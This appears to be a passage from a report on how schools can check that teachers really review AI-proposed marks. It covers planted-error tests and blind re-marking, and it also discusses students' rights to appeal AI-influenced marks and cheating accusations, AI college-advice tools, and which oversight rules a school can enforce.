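| 100 | 65 | 55 to 74 per cent |

A teacher who catches five of eight planted errors could be one of the best reviewers in the school or one of the worst. Exam boards have the same problem even with far more data. AQA's *Inside assessment* (2019) estimates that judging one marker on a question worth 13 to 20 marks takes 22 to 52 test responses for 80 per cent assurance, and 35 to 82 for 95 per cent. In its worked example, ten markers had each seen about 20 test responses on each of six questions, and in 12 of the 60 combinations of marker and question that was too few even for 80 per cent assurance. These figures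 are for marking rather than reviewing, so they do not transfer exactly, but eight planted errors per teacher is clearly far too few.

A school with two English teachers can manage perhaps 20 planted errors a term. It can combine a year's results to reach 60, provided the supplier hasn't changed the model, or pool results with another department or a neighbouring school that uses the same tool. Going from 40 to 100 planted errors narrows the range by only about nine percentage points, which is probably not worth another 23 hours of work.

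### What a clean sample of 60 scripts means

Blind re-marking instead estimates how many wrong marks remain after the teachers have finished. If colleagues re-mark 60 essays and find no errors, that does not prove that all the marks are right.

But if 5 per cent of all the marks were wrong, the chance of drawing 60 correct ones in a row would still be about 4.6 per cent (0.95 to the power of 60), and at a lower error rate it would be higher. So the department can claim, with 95 per cent confidence, only that no more than about 5 per cent of its marks are wrong, which could mean 30 of the 600. When a sample contains no errors, dividing three by the sample size gives roughly this limit. To lower the limit to 1 per cent, colleagues would have to re-mark 300 essays without finding an error, which would take 25 hours.

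Very small schools have a slight advantage here. If there are only 120 essays, and 60 are checked and all are right, probably no more than about four of the other 60 are wrong.

A sample of essays is unlikely to be perfectly clean anyway. In a study that AQA describes, which involved no AI, 43 people marked answers to psychology questions. On a short-answer question, 98 per cent of their marks fell within tolerance of the principal examiner's mark, compared with 72 per cent on a 12-mark discussion question. If the re-marker and the first teacher disagree about a dozen of the 60 essays, some of those disagreements will be the re-marker's mistakes, so a third person should read the disputed essays before anyone counts an error.

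The sample must also cover the whole range of marks. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a recruiting manager who is trained to review every candidate a tool has scored, but who looks properly at the "green" candidates and only glances at the "red" ones before rejecting them. A check of the green files alone would miss this. A teacher might similarly read the essays with high proposed marks, because they are more enjoyable, and accept the low marks with little review. The EDPS checklist gives the example of sampling 10 per cent of decisions, including both positive and negative outcomes. A sample of 60 from the 600 essays meets that share, and the coordinator can draw 20 each from the low, middle and high AI marks, as long as she reweights the results if the three groups differ in size.

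### How planted tests have worked elsewhere

No school appears to have published the results of planting wrong AI marks for its own teachers to find. Exam boards in England and Wales have the most relevant experience, because they have tested human markers with planted work for years, a practice they call seeding. Senior examiners choose some students' answers before marking starts and agree a definitive mark and a tolerance for each (Ofqual, *Exam marking*, 2018). These answers typically make up about 5 per cent of what an examiner marks on screen (Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira, *Marking consistency metrics*, 2016). The examiner doesn't know which they are and can't see the definitive mark. An examiner who strays outside the tolerance may get guidance or retraining, or have to stop marking. The student always receives the definitive mark, so the test doesn't harm students. AQA alone recorded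 about 12 million seed responses in 2018.

The main difference from a seeded-error test is that the examiners see no proposed mark, so the boards measure whether people mark accurately, not whether they resist a wrong suggestion. A good result on one test may not predict a good result on the other. But the practical problems are much the same, and the boards have already faced them.

Seeding works well for simple questions. In the physics data that Rhead and colleagues collected for 2015, examiners gave exactly the definitive mark on about 95 per cent of 2.2 million seed responses. The method is less reliable where the definitive mark is debatable. If most examiners agree on a different mark, they may be right. Rhead and colleagues also warn that examiners may remember a seed they have met before, and that a board could improve its figures by removing the seeds that people fail. A school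 could do the same if a coordinator discarded a planted error as "unfair" because nobody caught it.

Most of the 50 examiners interviewed for Ofqual's *Quality of Marking Qualitative Research Study* (2014) acknowledged that on-screen marking allowed better quality control. But the red and green lights, the talk of "failing" seeds and the loud alarms added to the insecurity and "panic" of examiners who were already losing confidence. Some of them stopped thinking about the mark scheme and began "battling" the system. Senior examiners noticed that some struggling examiners gave only marks in the middle of the band, because that was the safest way to pass the next seed.

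This side effect is serious because the test was making the marking worse. Teachers facing planted AI errors could protect themselves differently, by changing many marks by a point or two so that nobody can say they approved without thinking. The re-marked sample would show these changes as spoiled marks.

The examiners found it helpful to talk to team leaders who answered quickly and explained why the system had stopped them. The Welsh board WJEC has stopped examiners discuss the problem with a team leader or principal examiner and mark some further items before they return to live marking.

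Scientific journals have tried something closer to the seeded-error test, and reviewers missed most of the errors. *Keep calm and carry on* describes a study that put nine major errors into each of three papers and sent them to reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal. Between 418 and 522 people reviewed each paper, and on average they spotted no more than three of the nine errors. In a 1998 study by Godlee, Gale and Martyn, which *The Peer Review Process* cites, no reviewer found more than five of eight planted errors. These reviewers were experts reading work in their own field, but they were looking for problems in a whole paper rather than checking one number. Their detection rates therefore don't predict how teachers would do, though they make a result of 65 per cent less shocking.

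Many airports use planted tests to keep screeners alert as well as to measure their performance. Their X-ray systems insert images of weapons into pictures of ordinary bags, and the screener learns immediately whether she spotted the weapon. Without these tests, screeners would see almost no weapons and get almost no feedback, and people are more likely to miss things they rarely see. Research on these systems recommends pooling a lot of data, from a large and varied library of images, before judging an individual screener.

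Seeded errors may therefore be useful beyond the one-term test. Teachers who know that wrong marks are coming will probably look harder, so a result of 65 per cent is more likely to overstate the department's usual vigilance than to understate it. Continuing to plant errors at a low rate all year may make that extra care normal. EDPS lists the regular injection of anomalies as an aid to vigilance for this reason. ICO includes "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information among its options for making sure that human input is meaningful, but neither body says how well these methods work.

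### Protecting students and staff

A planted error must never reach a student. Using old essays removes most of the risk, because no current student is waiting for the mark. If the task is new and the coordinator has to use current essays, she should first get an agreed mark for each, keep the list of those marks outside the marking software and block release of the whole batch. Before the marks go out, a second person should compare the list with the gradebook itself, in case an automatic update has restored a planted mark.

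A planted wrong mark might also feed into a system that flags students at risk, or appear in an app that parents can see. Some marking tools learn from teachers' corrections and could learn from the test too. The ICO asks for controls that stop human reviewers from introducing errors into a system's later decisions, and a coordinator who plants errors on purpose has even more reason to keep them out of those decisions.

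The staff should know in advance that the test will happen, though not which essays are in it. A secret test might give a more honest figure the first time, but it would probably be the last one that anybody cooperated with. The agreement, with the union where there is one, should settle these points in writing:

- who can see results for individual teachers, and when the school deletes them
- whether the hours for the test come out of existing workload
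- that the results will not feed into appraisal or pay
- what happens if the test turns up something serious, such as a whole class's marks approved in a few minutes

Students whose essays nobody read have a claim to new marks, whatever the school has promised their teacher. This is awkward, but the school's agreement with teachers should cover it. The agreement can say that the school will always have such work marked again, and that it will begin the conversation with the teacher by asking how much time she had.

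After a failure, the EDPS checklist calls for reviewing the system, "not scapegoating", and looking for the root cause. The test data often point to one. If most of the missed errors come late in a batch of 60, the batches are too long. If all five teachers miss the same kind of error, such as a good inference that the AI ignored, the cause is more likely to be the tool, or a screen that shows the AI's comments above the essay. If teachers caught errors in the weeks before the mock exams but missed them during the exams, they had too much else to do. The EDPS recommends limiting the workload per shift and assigning no other tasks during oversight. A school can hardly promise teachers time free of other tasks, but it can avoid scheduling 120 reviews in the week they write reports.

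Examiners also complained most often about time when Ofqual asked them about the main challenges of marking reliably. A school that responds to missed errors with a training day, without giving teachers more time to review, may be addressing the wrong problem.

If one teacher still misses far more planted errors than her colleagues after several terms, and the school has dealt with workload and tools, it has a fair reason to offer her help. Until then, it should report results only for the department as a whole. Even departmental results need care, because a table ranking departments by detection rate would give each a reason to plant easy errors. Ofqual's *Opportunities for improving quality of marking* mentions the regulator's earlier view that publishing consistency figures based on live monitoring might compromise the monitoring.

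### What to demand from suppliers

Most of these measures depend on software that records the necessary data, and a school has more influence over that before it signs a contract than afterwards. Getting Smart advises schools not to buy a product that doesn't let teachers override and control its content. Schools should be just as unwilling to buy one that doesn't let them check whether teachers use those controls.

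| What to ask for | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| The AI's original mark and comments, the final mark, the reviewer and the times, for approvals as well as changes | Override rates and time per script |
| The version of the model, rubric and instructions behind each mark | Telling a change in the tool from a change in the teachers |
| Export of all these records in a form a spreadsheet can open | Analysis without the supplier's help |
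| A setting that hides the AI's mark and comments until the teacher has entered her own mark | Human-first marking and blind re-marking |
| A way to add test essays with a chosen AI mark, and keep them out of reports and training data | Seeded errors |

The log must keep the AI's original mark when the teacher changes it. With the hidden-mark setting, it should also keep the teacher's first entry. Otherwise she can type any number to reveal the AI's mark and then replace it, and the log won't show that she did.

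Some marking software already has functions similar to those needed for adding test essays. In software from Janison, an assessment company, a chief marker can turn any marked response into a seed script and set how often markers receive one. Markers can also get a seed as their first script of the day. These seeds test human markers, so a supplier of AI marking would need to add the wrong AI mark, which is a small addition.

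Brookings recommends that districts keep versioned decision logs for at least five years and, during a pilot, send them to an independent evaluator every week. It also wants suppliers to let qualified outsiders test their systems on difficult cases. The EU's AI Act requires schools to keep logs for only six months, so a school could delete the record of an October essay before a dispute about the year's grade in June. But children's marks are sensitive, and there is little reason to keep their names in the log for five years. A school could keep the full log until the appeals deadline and an anonymous version after that.

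### When teachers use general chatbots

If a teacher pastes essays into a general chatbot from her own account, the school has only the final marks. It can't recover the chatbot's original suggestions by running the essays again, because the same essay can get a different mark on a different day.

The school can still run the two most informative measures. Blind re-marking needs only the essays and the final marks. A seeded-error test can be done on paper, much as Faas and colleagues gave participants printed answers with the AI's points beside them. The coordinator prepares a pack of essays with AI marks, some of them wrong, and each teacher reviews it as she would her own chatbot's output. She knows it is a test and may be more careful than usual, so the result should be treated as an upper limit on what she catches when marking at home.

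For ordinary marking, a shared spreadsheet is enough, with columns for the teacher's own mark, the chatbot's mark, the final mark and the date. If the teacher enters her own mark before opening the chatbot, the school also gets human-first marking. But she could fill in all four columns afterwards without anyone knowing. Conversations saved in a school chatbot account are harder to fake, and using a school account also keeps students' work out of personal ones, but someone then has to match each conversation to an essay.

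If neither is practical, the school can let teachers use chatbots to turn their own notes into comments but not to propose marks. It cannot prove that everyone complies, but at least it will not officially rely on AI marks that it cannot check.

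## Keeping students in control of AI guidance and decisions about them

When a teacher misses an error in an AI's mark, only the student is left to catch it. If her essay deserved 15 and got 11, she has no say in the decision unless she can find out where the mark came from and get someone to reconsider it. An appeal can't restore the practice in thinking that the essay was meant to give her, which she missed if she asked a chatbot for an argument before forming her own.

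A student can lose control over how AI guides her work without losing control over decisions about her, and the reverse is also possible. She may write every word of an essay herself but have no way to contest the mark, or have a generous right to appeal the mark on an essay she cannot explain.

### A disputed mark

To object to a mark, a student has to know that AI helped decide it, see the reasons, reach a person who will reassess the work, and have time to object before the mark is used. Data-protection law provides some of this for significant automated decisions, but homework marks rarely qualify, so the school has to provide it.

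Suppose the 11 comes back with the note "Software proposed this mark, and Ms Khan read your essay and confirmed it." The student learns much more from this than from a line in the privacy policy saying that the school "may use AI". Without the note, she would probably assume that a teacher who knows her had read her argument and found it weak.

The reasons for a mark have to be specific enough for the student to dispute. If she gets an 11 and the comments say only that her analysis is uneven, she can reply only that the mark feels low, but if they say that the essay draws no inference about the narrator, she can point to one in her third paragraph. The teacher should give the reasons herself, because a chatbot asked to justify an 11 will usually produce something plausible, whether or not it explains how the essay got that mark.

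A colleague then marks a clean copy, without the 11 or the AI's comments. If she gives it a 14 and the school averages the two marks, the student gets 12.5, and the mistaken 11 still counts for half of the result. It would be fairer to use the new mark, or to ask a third teacher when the gap is large. The school should also say beforehand whether a mark can go down on appeal, since a student who fears losing marks may not appeal.

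The right deadline for an appeal depends on how the mark will be used. Two weeks is generous for a homework essay but too late if the department decides next term's sets two days after returning the marks. In that case, the school can postpone the decision or hold a place open. If students appeal against 30 of 600 marks in a term, re-marking those essays at five minutes each takes only two and a half hours.

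Appeals are harder to handle in public exams. Sky News reported that Bauckham, Ofqual's chief regulator, told MPs that students taking important exams should be able to ask why they got a particular mark. They can already request a second human review, but he warned that such appeals would be hard to run if AI had been the primary marker. One likely difficulty is that no examiner would have marked the script, so the reviewer would have no human judgement to check. Another is that a software fault may affect thousands of scripts, while appeals correct only the marks of those who complain. Schools face a smaller version of this second problem, so when an appeal shows that the tool gave no credit for a good inference, the teacher should check the rest of the class's essays for the same mistake.

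### A disputed accusation of AI cheating

Accusations need more care, because the student has to answer a claim about how she worked and the penalty can be severe. Ofqual's *Talking to students about AI in coursework* (2026) warns that a student who uses AI to generate coursework without disclosing it can lose the whole qualification. It also says some students may be about to submit coursework without having talked directly with their teacher about what is acceptable.

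In April, Ofqual's *Artificial intelligence malpractice and assessment* (2026) advised awarding organisations to use detection tools "as sources of evidence rather than as sole determinants", and to consider the risk of false positives and false negatives. The advice is sound, but the note creates no new requirements, and a student could not enforce it against her school.

Suppose students submit 1,000 pieces of coursework, 50 of which contain AI writing that breaks the rules. A detector flags 80 per cent of those 50 and 2 per cent of the honest work. A teacher then asks each flagged student to explain their work. Assume that 90 per cent of the honest students can do this well, and 30 per cent of those who broke the rules.

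| | Broke the rules | Honest |
|---|---|---|
| All coursework | 50 | 950 |
| Flagged by the detector | 40 | 19 |
| Flagged, and the student explains it well | 12 | 17 |
| Flagged, and the student cannot explain it | 28 | 2 |

The detector clears 98 per cent of honest students, yet about a third of the students it flags are honest. Most flagged students who explain their work well are honest. One in 15 of those who cannot is also honest, perhaps having been nervous or having written the essay months earlier. Both kinds of evidence may also be wrong about the same students. If a detector tends to flag students who write in a second language, some of them may also struggle to explain their work aloud.

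Now take a student whose history coursework gets a score of "85 per cent AI". That figure is not the chance that she cheated, which also depends on how common cheating is and how often the detector is wrong. JCQ requires teachers who doubt that work is authentic to investigate and take appropriate action. A fair investigation could go like this:

1. The teacher tells her which passages are in doubt, which tool flagged them and what other evidence there is.
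2. She gets several days to find notes, drafts and the document's editing history.
3. Someone who did not make the accusation asks her about her sources and choices, and checks what her teacher had told her about using AI.
4. That person decides on all the evidence and gives written reasons.
5. She can appeal to someone else before the deadline for submitting coursework.

Drafts are useful evidence but not conclusive. A student can retype a chatbot's essay slowly enough to produce a convincing editing history, while an honest student may have drafted on paper and leave no editing history. Bauckham suggested asking students to present the same information in a different format, or having teachers sign detailed statements about how students did the work, but he said no such step would eliminate the risk of cheating. If the evidence remains evenly balanced, the school should drop the accusation,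 even though some cheating will go unpunished, because otherwise it would punish students who did nothing wrong.

### How advice narrows options without a decision

A student can appeal against a mark because somebody gave it to her, but advice is harder to contest because it can change what she does without anyone making a decision.

Naviance, a college-search tool that more than 40 per cent of US high-school students can use, shows how this happens. For each college, it plots the grades and test scores of past applicants from the student's own school, in green for those who got in and red for those who didn't. Dashed lines mark the averages of the successful applicants. A student just below the lines may conclude that she has no chance, although many of the students who got in were also below them. Naviance doesn't show a plot for colleges that too few students from her school have applied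 to.

*Showing high-achieving college applicants past admissions outcomes increases undermatching* (Tomkins, Grossman and colleagues, 2023) compared applications from about 70,000 students at 220 public high schools before and after the schools adopted a tool that displayed those outcomes. A student "undermatched" if she applied only to colleges less competitive than her test scores warranted. Among the strongest quarter of students, the share who undermatched rose from 15 to 24 per cent. The tool did not make AI recommendations, and the study was not a randomised trial, though the result held after controlling for grades, test scores and background. These students had no decision to appeal, because no college had rejected them and no counsellor had advised them against applying.

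Information about admission chances can also widen a student's options. Tomkins and colleagues cite earlier research in which Naviance increased attendance at four-year colleges, especially among students from poorer families. *College Application Mistakes and the Design of Information Policies at Scale* (Larroucau, Rios and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment that gave applicants personalised information on their chances and on the programmes. Among students who previously had no match, this raised the probability of getting a place by 44 per cent. The way a tool presents the odds therefore matters, and a school should check whether its students' applications become more or less ambitious after it adopts one.

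Many students now get this advice from chatbots, outside any system the school runs. The education company EAB surveyed more than 5,000 US high-school students and found that 46 per cent used AI in their college search, up from 26 per cent in spring 2025 (eSchool News, *Nearly half of high school students now use AI in college search*, 2026). Eighteen per cent had ruled out a college because of something they found through AI. Prothero (2026) notes that such tools can help students without easy access to a good counsellor. But those students may also get worse suggestions. The Progressive Policy Institute describes research in which affluent students were up to three times more likely to see colleges with strong track records, both in ordinary search results and in Google's AI summaries.

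Learning paths narrow a pupil's options more slowly. If software keeps giving a pupil easier exercises after a bad week, she may never meet the material she needs for the higher set. By the time a teacher decides on sets, the pupil has a real gap in her knowledge, so placing her in a lower set looks correct.

At-risk flags can do the same, depending on how the school uses them. If a flag leads a tutor to ask whether a student wants help, a mistake does her little harm. If the school moves her to an easier course because of the flag, the flag has determined her placement. The student often knows something that is missing from the system's data, for example that her ten absences were for hospital appointments, so she should be told about the flag and be able to correct the facts behind it. People who know students can also add to a prediction. In *Human versus Machine*, college advisers slightly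 outperformed an algorithm at predicting where high-achieving students from lower-income families would enrol.

### What a real choice to decline looks like

Most advice software lets a student ignore its suggestions, but she has little choice if she sees no other options. Better software would have her list her own options first, then show the AI's suggestions with a reason for each, and let her ask for some that don't fit her profile. Ignoring a suggestion should take no more effort than accepting it, and should not lower her progress score or trigger a warning to her parents. If a learning path tells her to repeat a whole unit, she could take a short test instead.

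She also needs someone else to ask, which is hard to provide in the United States. All4Ed's *The Power of One* puts the average there at 376 students per counsellor, against a recommended 250. At that ratio, a counsellor would need about ten working weeks to spend an hour with each student. EAB adds that counsellors may not know how much their students rely on AI, and if they don't, they cannot correct bad advice.

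One way to divide the work is to let AI handle routine questions about deadlines and requirements. *AdvisorX* (2025) tested a chatbot that drafted answers for university advisers to review. The eight advisers in the study preferred to respond personally when a case was urgent or emotionally sensitive. They reviewed invented scenarios at one institution, so the study doesn't show whether students would do better with this arrangement.

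### College advice with an AI label

Students can discount AI advice only if they know it came from an AI. Brookings reports that fewer high-school students accepted college-counselling advice based on hard measures, such as test scores, when they were told it came from an AI.

The source is a Greek experiment by Hemanshu Das, Sofoklis Goulas and Faidra Monachou, which Monachou lists as the working paper *Why Students Reject AI for Human Counselors in College Applications*. Monachou (2024) registered a plan, *Understanding Student Perceptions of College Applications Recommendations*, for 1,100 students to fill in paper questionnaires at school. Each student would read about three fictional applicants and the advice they had received. Half the students would be told that the advice came from a career counsellor, and half that it came from an algorithm. The applicants would be weighing a programme's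 prestige against its location, their own interests or their chance of admission. Students would say whether each applicant should follow the advice or keep the original choice.

In an article for the Greek newspaper To Vima, Goulas reported that 73 per cent of the students were willing to use algorithmic recommendations for their own applications. Whether they took the advice depended on how much they trusted the adviser's intentions, not on how capable they thought it was. The students' willingness seems to conflict with the working paper's title, though a student can be open to such tools in general and still reject a particular recommendation.

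Neither Brookings nor Goulas gives the size of the fall in uptake. The students were advising fictional people and had nothing at stake, although Brookings describes the fall as aversion to algorithms "when the stakes are high". The result also doesn't show that the students were right to be wary, since the advice was the same under both labels. If students care about intentions, a school should tell them who pays for the tool and whether colleges can buy a better position in its results.

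Monachou (2026) registered a more realistic follow-up, *AI Recommendations for Centralized University Applications*. About 1,100 Greek students would choose up to five programmes and then see recommendations based on their own profiles. Comparing each student's list before and after would show whether the advice widened or narrowed it. The registry lists no results yet.

### Whether students notice wrong feedback

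Even a good appeals process misses errors that students don't notice, and students are least likely to notice errors in their favour. Li, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Am I Wrong, or Is the Autograder Wrong?*, studied students who explained computer code in plain English and had an AI mark their answers. When the AI marked wrong answers as right, students learned less, largely because they failed to detect the mistake. They paid little attention to the feedback once told they were right, and seemed reluctant to conclude that they were wrong. Right answers marked wrong harmed learning among students who only took a survey, but not among those the researchers interviewed, who engaged more with the feedback.

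A school that uses software to mark practice quizzes could ask students to compare a few of the answers it marked correct with a model answer, since they are otherwise unlikely to recheck them.

Students' general attitude to AI feedback is a poor guide to what they do with it. Tanya Nazaretsky, who led a study at the Swiss university EPFL in which students preferred teachers' feedback, worries that those who distrust AI feedback will learn less from it, according to EPFL's *Students seem to prefer teacher feedback over AI feedback*. But a 2026 experiment, reported in *Students’ psychological biases towards teacher and AI-generated feedback*, suggests otherwise. In it, 52 advanced learners of Chinese received identical AI feedback on an essay, but half of them thought that it came from an experienced teacher. Those learners rated the feedback slightly higher on all seven scales, though none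 of the differences was statistically significant. The learners who thought it came from AI made significantly more revisions (p = 0.017).

The researchers suggest that students may feel less judged by an AI and freer to experiment. Students may also have followed AI suggestions more mechanically. A count of revisions can't rule this out, because it doesn't show whether the essays improved. The feedback contained no planted errors, so the experiment cannot show whether either label made students more alert to errors.

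### Thinking before or after using a chatbot

Some AI help leaves students worse at a task when they later do it without AI. Brookings cites a 2024 experiment with nearly 1,000 Turkish high-school students, in which unrestricted access to ChatGPT improved their answers during maths practice but reduced their later test scores by 17 per cent.

The timing of AI help may matter as much as the amount. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) asked 393 American adults to play city councillors deciding whether to accept a company's offer over polluted water. Participants had seven documents of varying reliability and either 10 or 30 minutes to write an essay explaining their decision. Some could use a chatbot based on GPT-4o only in the first third of the time, some only in the last third, some throughout and some never. Essays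 scored points mainly for valid arguments. Afterwards, participants summarised as many of the documents as they could remember, for up to one point each.

| Access to the chatbot | Essay score, 10 minutes | Essay score, 30 minutes | Documents recalled, 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 | 2.23 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 | 2.03 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 | 2.56 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 | 2.99 |

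With 10 minutes, people who had the chatbot from the start wrote significantly better essays than those who got it late. With 30 minutes, the order reversed. The reversal is statistically significant overall, but the differences between the 30-minute essays are not, so the abstract's claim that early access "impaired" performance is too strong for the essay results alone. On recall, only the difference between constant access and no access was clearly significant.

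Among people who started alone, those given an extra 20 minutes produced about two more arguments that the chatbot had not given them than those with only 10 minutes did. Among people who had the chatbot from the start, the extra time made almost no difference to that number. People who got the chatbot late also had a better balance of arguments for and against than people who never had it, apparently because some of them asked it for the other side of the case and added it.

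The participants were paid adults doing one task, and no one tested a week later what they had learned. Still, the result supports a classroom rule that students plan and draft longer work before they open a chatbot, then use it to look for objections. Participants' ratings of their own critical thinking barely differed between the groups, so teachers shouldn't rely on students to tell them whether the AI is doing their thinking.

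In a university field experiment, Gallegos found that showing students how to use a course's AI assistant as a tutor raised final-exam results by 0.21 standard deviations and the probability of passing by 12 percentage points.

### AI tutors whose messages a person approves

A school can also put a person between the AI and the student. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by researchers from Google and the maths platform Eedi, reports on a trial with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five UK secondary schools. When pupils got a question wrong, they received either a written hint or a chat with a tutor. In some chats the tutor wrote the messages. In others Google's LearnLM model drafted them, and the tutor approved, edited or replaced each one before the pupil saw it.

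The 17 tutors approved 74.4 per cent of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts unchanged, or 76.4 per cent if edits of one or two characters, usually to an emoji, are ignored. Of the edits, 44.3 per cent adjusted the pace, often because LearnLM kept asking questions after the pupil had understood and wanted to leave. Another 19.5 per cent changed the tone.

| Support after a wrong answer | Then got the same question right | Got any later question in the unit right | Got the first question on the next topic right |
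|---|---|---|---|
| Written hint | 65.4% | 86.8% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor | 91.2% | 94.9% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM with a tutor's approval | 93.0% | 95.4% | 66.2% |

Supervised AI's 5.5-point advantage over human tutors on the next topic is promising but uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval from −1.4 to +12.4 points. It is safer to conclude that supervised AI did about as well as human tutors, and that both did much better than hints at helping pupils correct a mistake.

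The researchers also report only five factual errors, or 0.1 per cent of all drafts. But they looked for errors only in the 926 drafts that tutors had changed, so the count covers errors that tutors caught and omits any in the 2,691 drafts they approved unchanged. The trial also had no group that used LearnLM without supervision, so it cannot show how much the tutors' approval added. Although pupils knew that their tutors might use AI, the screen did not show which chats used it. That was sensible in an experiment, but a school that did the same would deprive pupils of information they need to question a strange answer.

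In *Tutor CoPilot* (2024), a larger American trial with 783 human tutors, some tutors could get suggestions from an AI while they taught. Their students passed the short test at the end of a session 66 per cent of the time, compared with 62 per cent for students whose tutors had no AI. *StudentBench* (2026) found equivalent learning gains from AI and human tutoring for the GRE, a graduate school admissions test. If similar results hold for children, it will become harder to justify, on grounds of learning alone, having a tutor approve every AI message. The LearnLM edits suggest another reason to keep a tutor involved, which is that a tutor can tell when a pupil has had enough.

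### Three checks that involve students

A school can test whether students are still doing the thinking by asking them to explain their work without AI. Talking to twelve students for five minutes each takes an hour. The teacher might ask why a student chose one piece of evidence over another, or what would change the student's mind. The teacher should also put these questions to some students who worked without AI, because many people struggle to explain essays they wrote themselves. Menard, in *Schools Should Judge AI by What Students Can Explain Without It*, also suggests asking students to name a question from the tool that made them reconsider and a moment when it did too much. Their answers should not count as evidence of cheating, or students will prepare for the conversation as they would for an interrogation.

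The second check is a short survey that asks students whether AI played a part in their last mark, whom they would go to if they thought the mark was wrong, and what the deadline is. The school knows the right answers, so it can score the replies. If only 24 of 60 randomly chosen students know how to appeal, the share of all students who know is probably between 29 and 53 per cent, and the school can learn little about the quality of the marks from a low number of appeals.

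The third is to count appeals and their outcomes by group. Suppose a school compares pupils eligible for free school meals with the rest, and blind re-marking of a sample suggests that 5 per cent of marks in each group are too low.

| | Eligible for free meals | Not eligible |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils, with one mark each | 200 | 600 |
| Marks that are probably too low | 10 | 30 |
| Appeals | 4 | 48 |
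| Marks raised on appeal | 3 | 16 |
| Share of low marks that appeals corrected | 30% | 53% |

Poorer pupils appealed a quarter as often as other pupils, and most of their low marks stayed in place. Because they won three of their four appeals, the school could wrongly conclude from success rates alone that the process favours them. The numbers are too small for the exact percentages to be reliable, but the gap in appeal rates is large enough to act on. The school could let a tutor appeal on a pupil's behalf, or re-mark a random sample from every class so that corrections depend less on who complains.

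The school should count accusations of AI cheating in the same way, including those it dropped. If pupils who speak English as an additional language make up 10% of the school but 40% of those accused and later cleared, the school should stop using the detector until it knows whether the software or teachers' suspicions caused the disparity.

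## What a school policy can and cannot enforce

Exam rules and data-protection law leave most homework, set placements and school reports to the school's own policy. A typical clause might be "Teachers must review all AI-generated grades." It would be hard to show that anyone had broken it. The teacher who clicked "approve" 120 times could say that she had reviewed the grades, since the clause doesn't explicitly require her to read the essays.

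### Rewriting the clause so that a breach would show

The term "AI-generated grades" is also unclear. In the Ipsos poll, 26 per cent of teachers who had tried AI-detection software relied on it at least a little when grading. If a teacher lowers a mark because of a detector's score, the mark may not count as AI-generated, even though AI influenced it.

Some teachers may not know that they are using AI. Education Week (2025) reported a survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a US non-profit, in which 24 per cent of teachers said their educational tools had added AI automatically. Use of AI grading tools was 45 per cent in the same survey, but in the Ipsos poll only 15 per cent of teachers who used AI used it for grading or written feedback. Part of the gap probably comes from differences in what people count as AI, though the surveys also asked different teachers different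 questions.

A stricter version of the clause could read:

1. This rule covers every mark that counts towards a report, a predicted grade or a set, if software suggested a mark, a grade band or a probability that AI wrote the work.
2. The class teacher decides the mark, and her name appears beside it in the gradebook.
3. She opens the student's work and the mark scheme, and enters her own mark before the software shows its suggestion.
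4. The gradebook keeps her first mark, the software's suggestion, the final mark and the times. She adds a one-line reason to a random tenth of the marks.
5. Each term, an assessment lead who does not teach the class checks 60 of these records, including marks on which teacher and software agreed. Colleagues re-mark 60 pieces of work without seeing any earlier mark.
6. A mark without a complete record is provisional, and the school does not use it until a teacher has marked the work. If more than three of the 60 records are incomplete, the department stops using the software until the head knows why.

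The sample should include cases where the teacher agreed with the AI, because a teacher who approves everything will have only agreements to review. Darapaneni and colleagues also want reviewers to look at both agreements and disagreements.

The extra time each addition requires depends on how quickly teachers work. These figures compare each addition with approving every mark in ten seconds, for an English department of five teachers with 600 essays a term.

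| Addition | Assumption | Extra staff time per term |
|---|---|---|
| Which decisions | The head of department lists the assignments that count | 1 hour |
| Who decides | The gradebook already holds the name | Almost none |
| What she must look at | Five minutes to read and mark each essay | 48 hours |
| What she records | Five seconds per first mark, 30 seconds per reason | 1 hour 20 minutes |
| Who samples | A minute per record, six hours of blind re-marking | 7 hours |
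| What follows | Twelve essays need marking again | 1 hour |

The total is about 58 hours, of which reading the essays takes 48. The other ten come to about two per teacher. If human-first marking saves each teacher six hours on 120 essays, as in the earlier example, her net saving is four hours. That is still useful, though few teachers report large savings. In the Ipsos poll, 77 per cent of teachers who use AI said it saved them at most two hours a week across all uses.

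The department could save about 19 hours by leaving out 240 practice essays. But a mark can become more important after the teacher has given it. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026) describes the same problem in policing, where an incident summary looks like routine administration until a supervisor uses it to decide whether to escalate a safeguarding concern. The clause therefore defines its scope by how the school uses a mark. If the head of English later wants to use practice marks to choose sets, someone has to read those essays first.

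The consequences in the last item apply to the mark and the software instead of the teacher. A teacher who expects a reprimand for an incomplete record has a reason to fill it in afterwards. A reprimand would also often be unfair, since *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) finds that human-in-the-loop arrangements can fail for reasons outside the reviewer's control.

### What documents can prove

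Even the stricter clause cannot make a teacher think about an essay. She can open the file, enter a score of 12 without reading it and then accept the software's score of 11, and her record would still be complete.

| Requirement | Evidence of a breach | How far a school can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| No fully automated decisions | A decision with no human entry | From documents, though an entry may be a reflex |
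| A named decision-maker | A mark with no name | From documents |
| A record of each decision | Missing fields or times | From documents |
| Notice and a route of appeal | No notice, or an appeal that nobody answered | From documents |
| Attention to the work | Planted errors that reviewers miss | An estimate for a department, rarely for one teacher |
| Independent judgement | Final marks that follow wrong suggestions | An estimate, from the same tests |
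| No private use of chatbots | An admission, or traces on a school device | Hardly at all |

A school that checks only documents can therefore get excellent results on those checks even if its staff review the AI's output poorly. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) shows how this could happen with Avola, a tool that helps caseworkers decide who is eligible for benefits. The public register of algorithms describes Avola as decision support and gives the caseworker the final say. In a hypothetical case, an eligible person could lose benefits because the tool used out-of-date information and the caseworker trusted it, thinking it only applied the law. The register's description would still be just as accurate.

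Teachers' private use of AI is even harder to police. Idaho bans AI grading, but a gradebook doesn't show whether a teacher photographed an essay at home and asked a chatbot for a mark. Searching teachers' personal phones would be unacceptable, and AI detectors are no more reliable on a teacher's comments than on a student's essay. A school can make private use less tempting by providing an approved tool and enough time to mark, but it cannot confirm that it has stopped.

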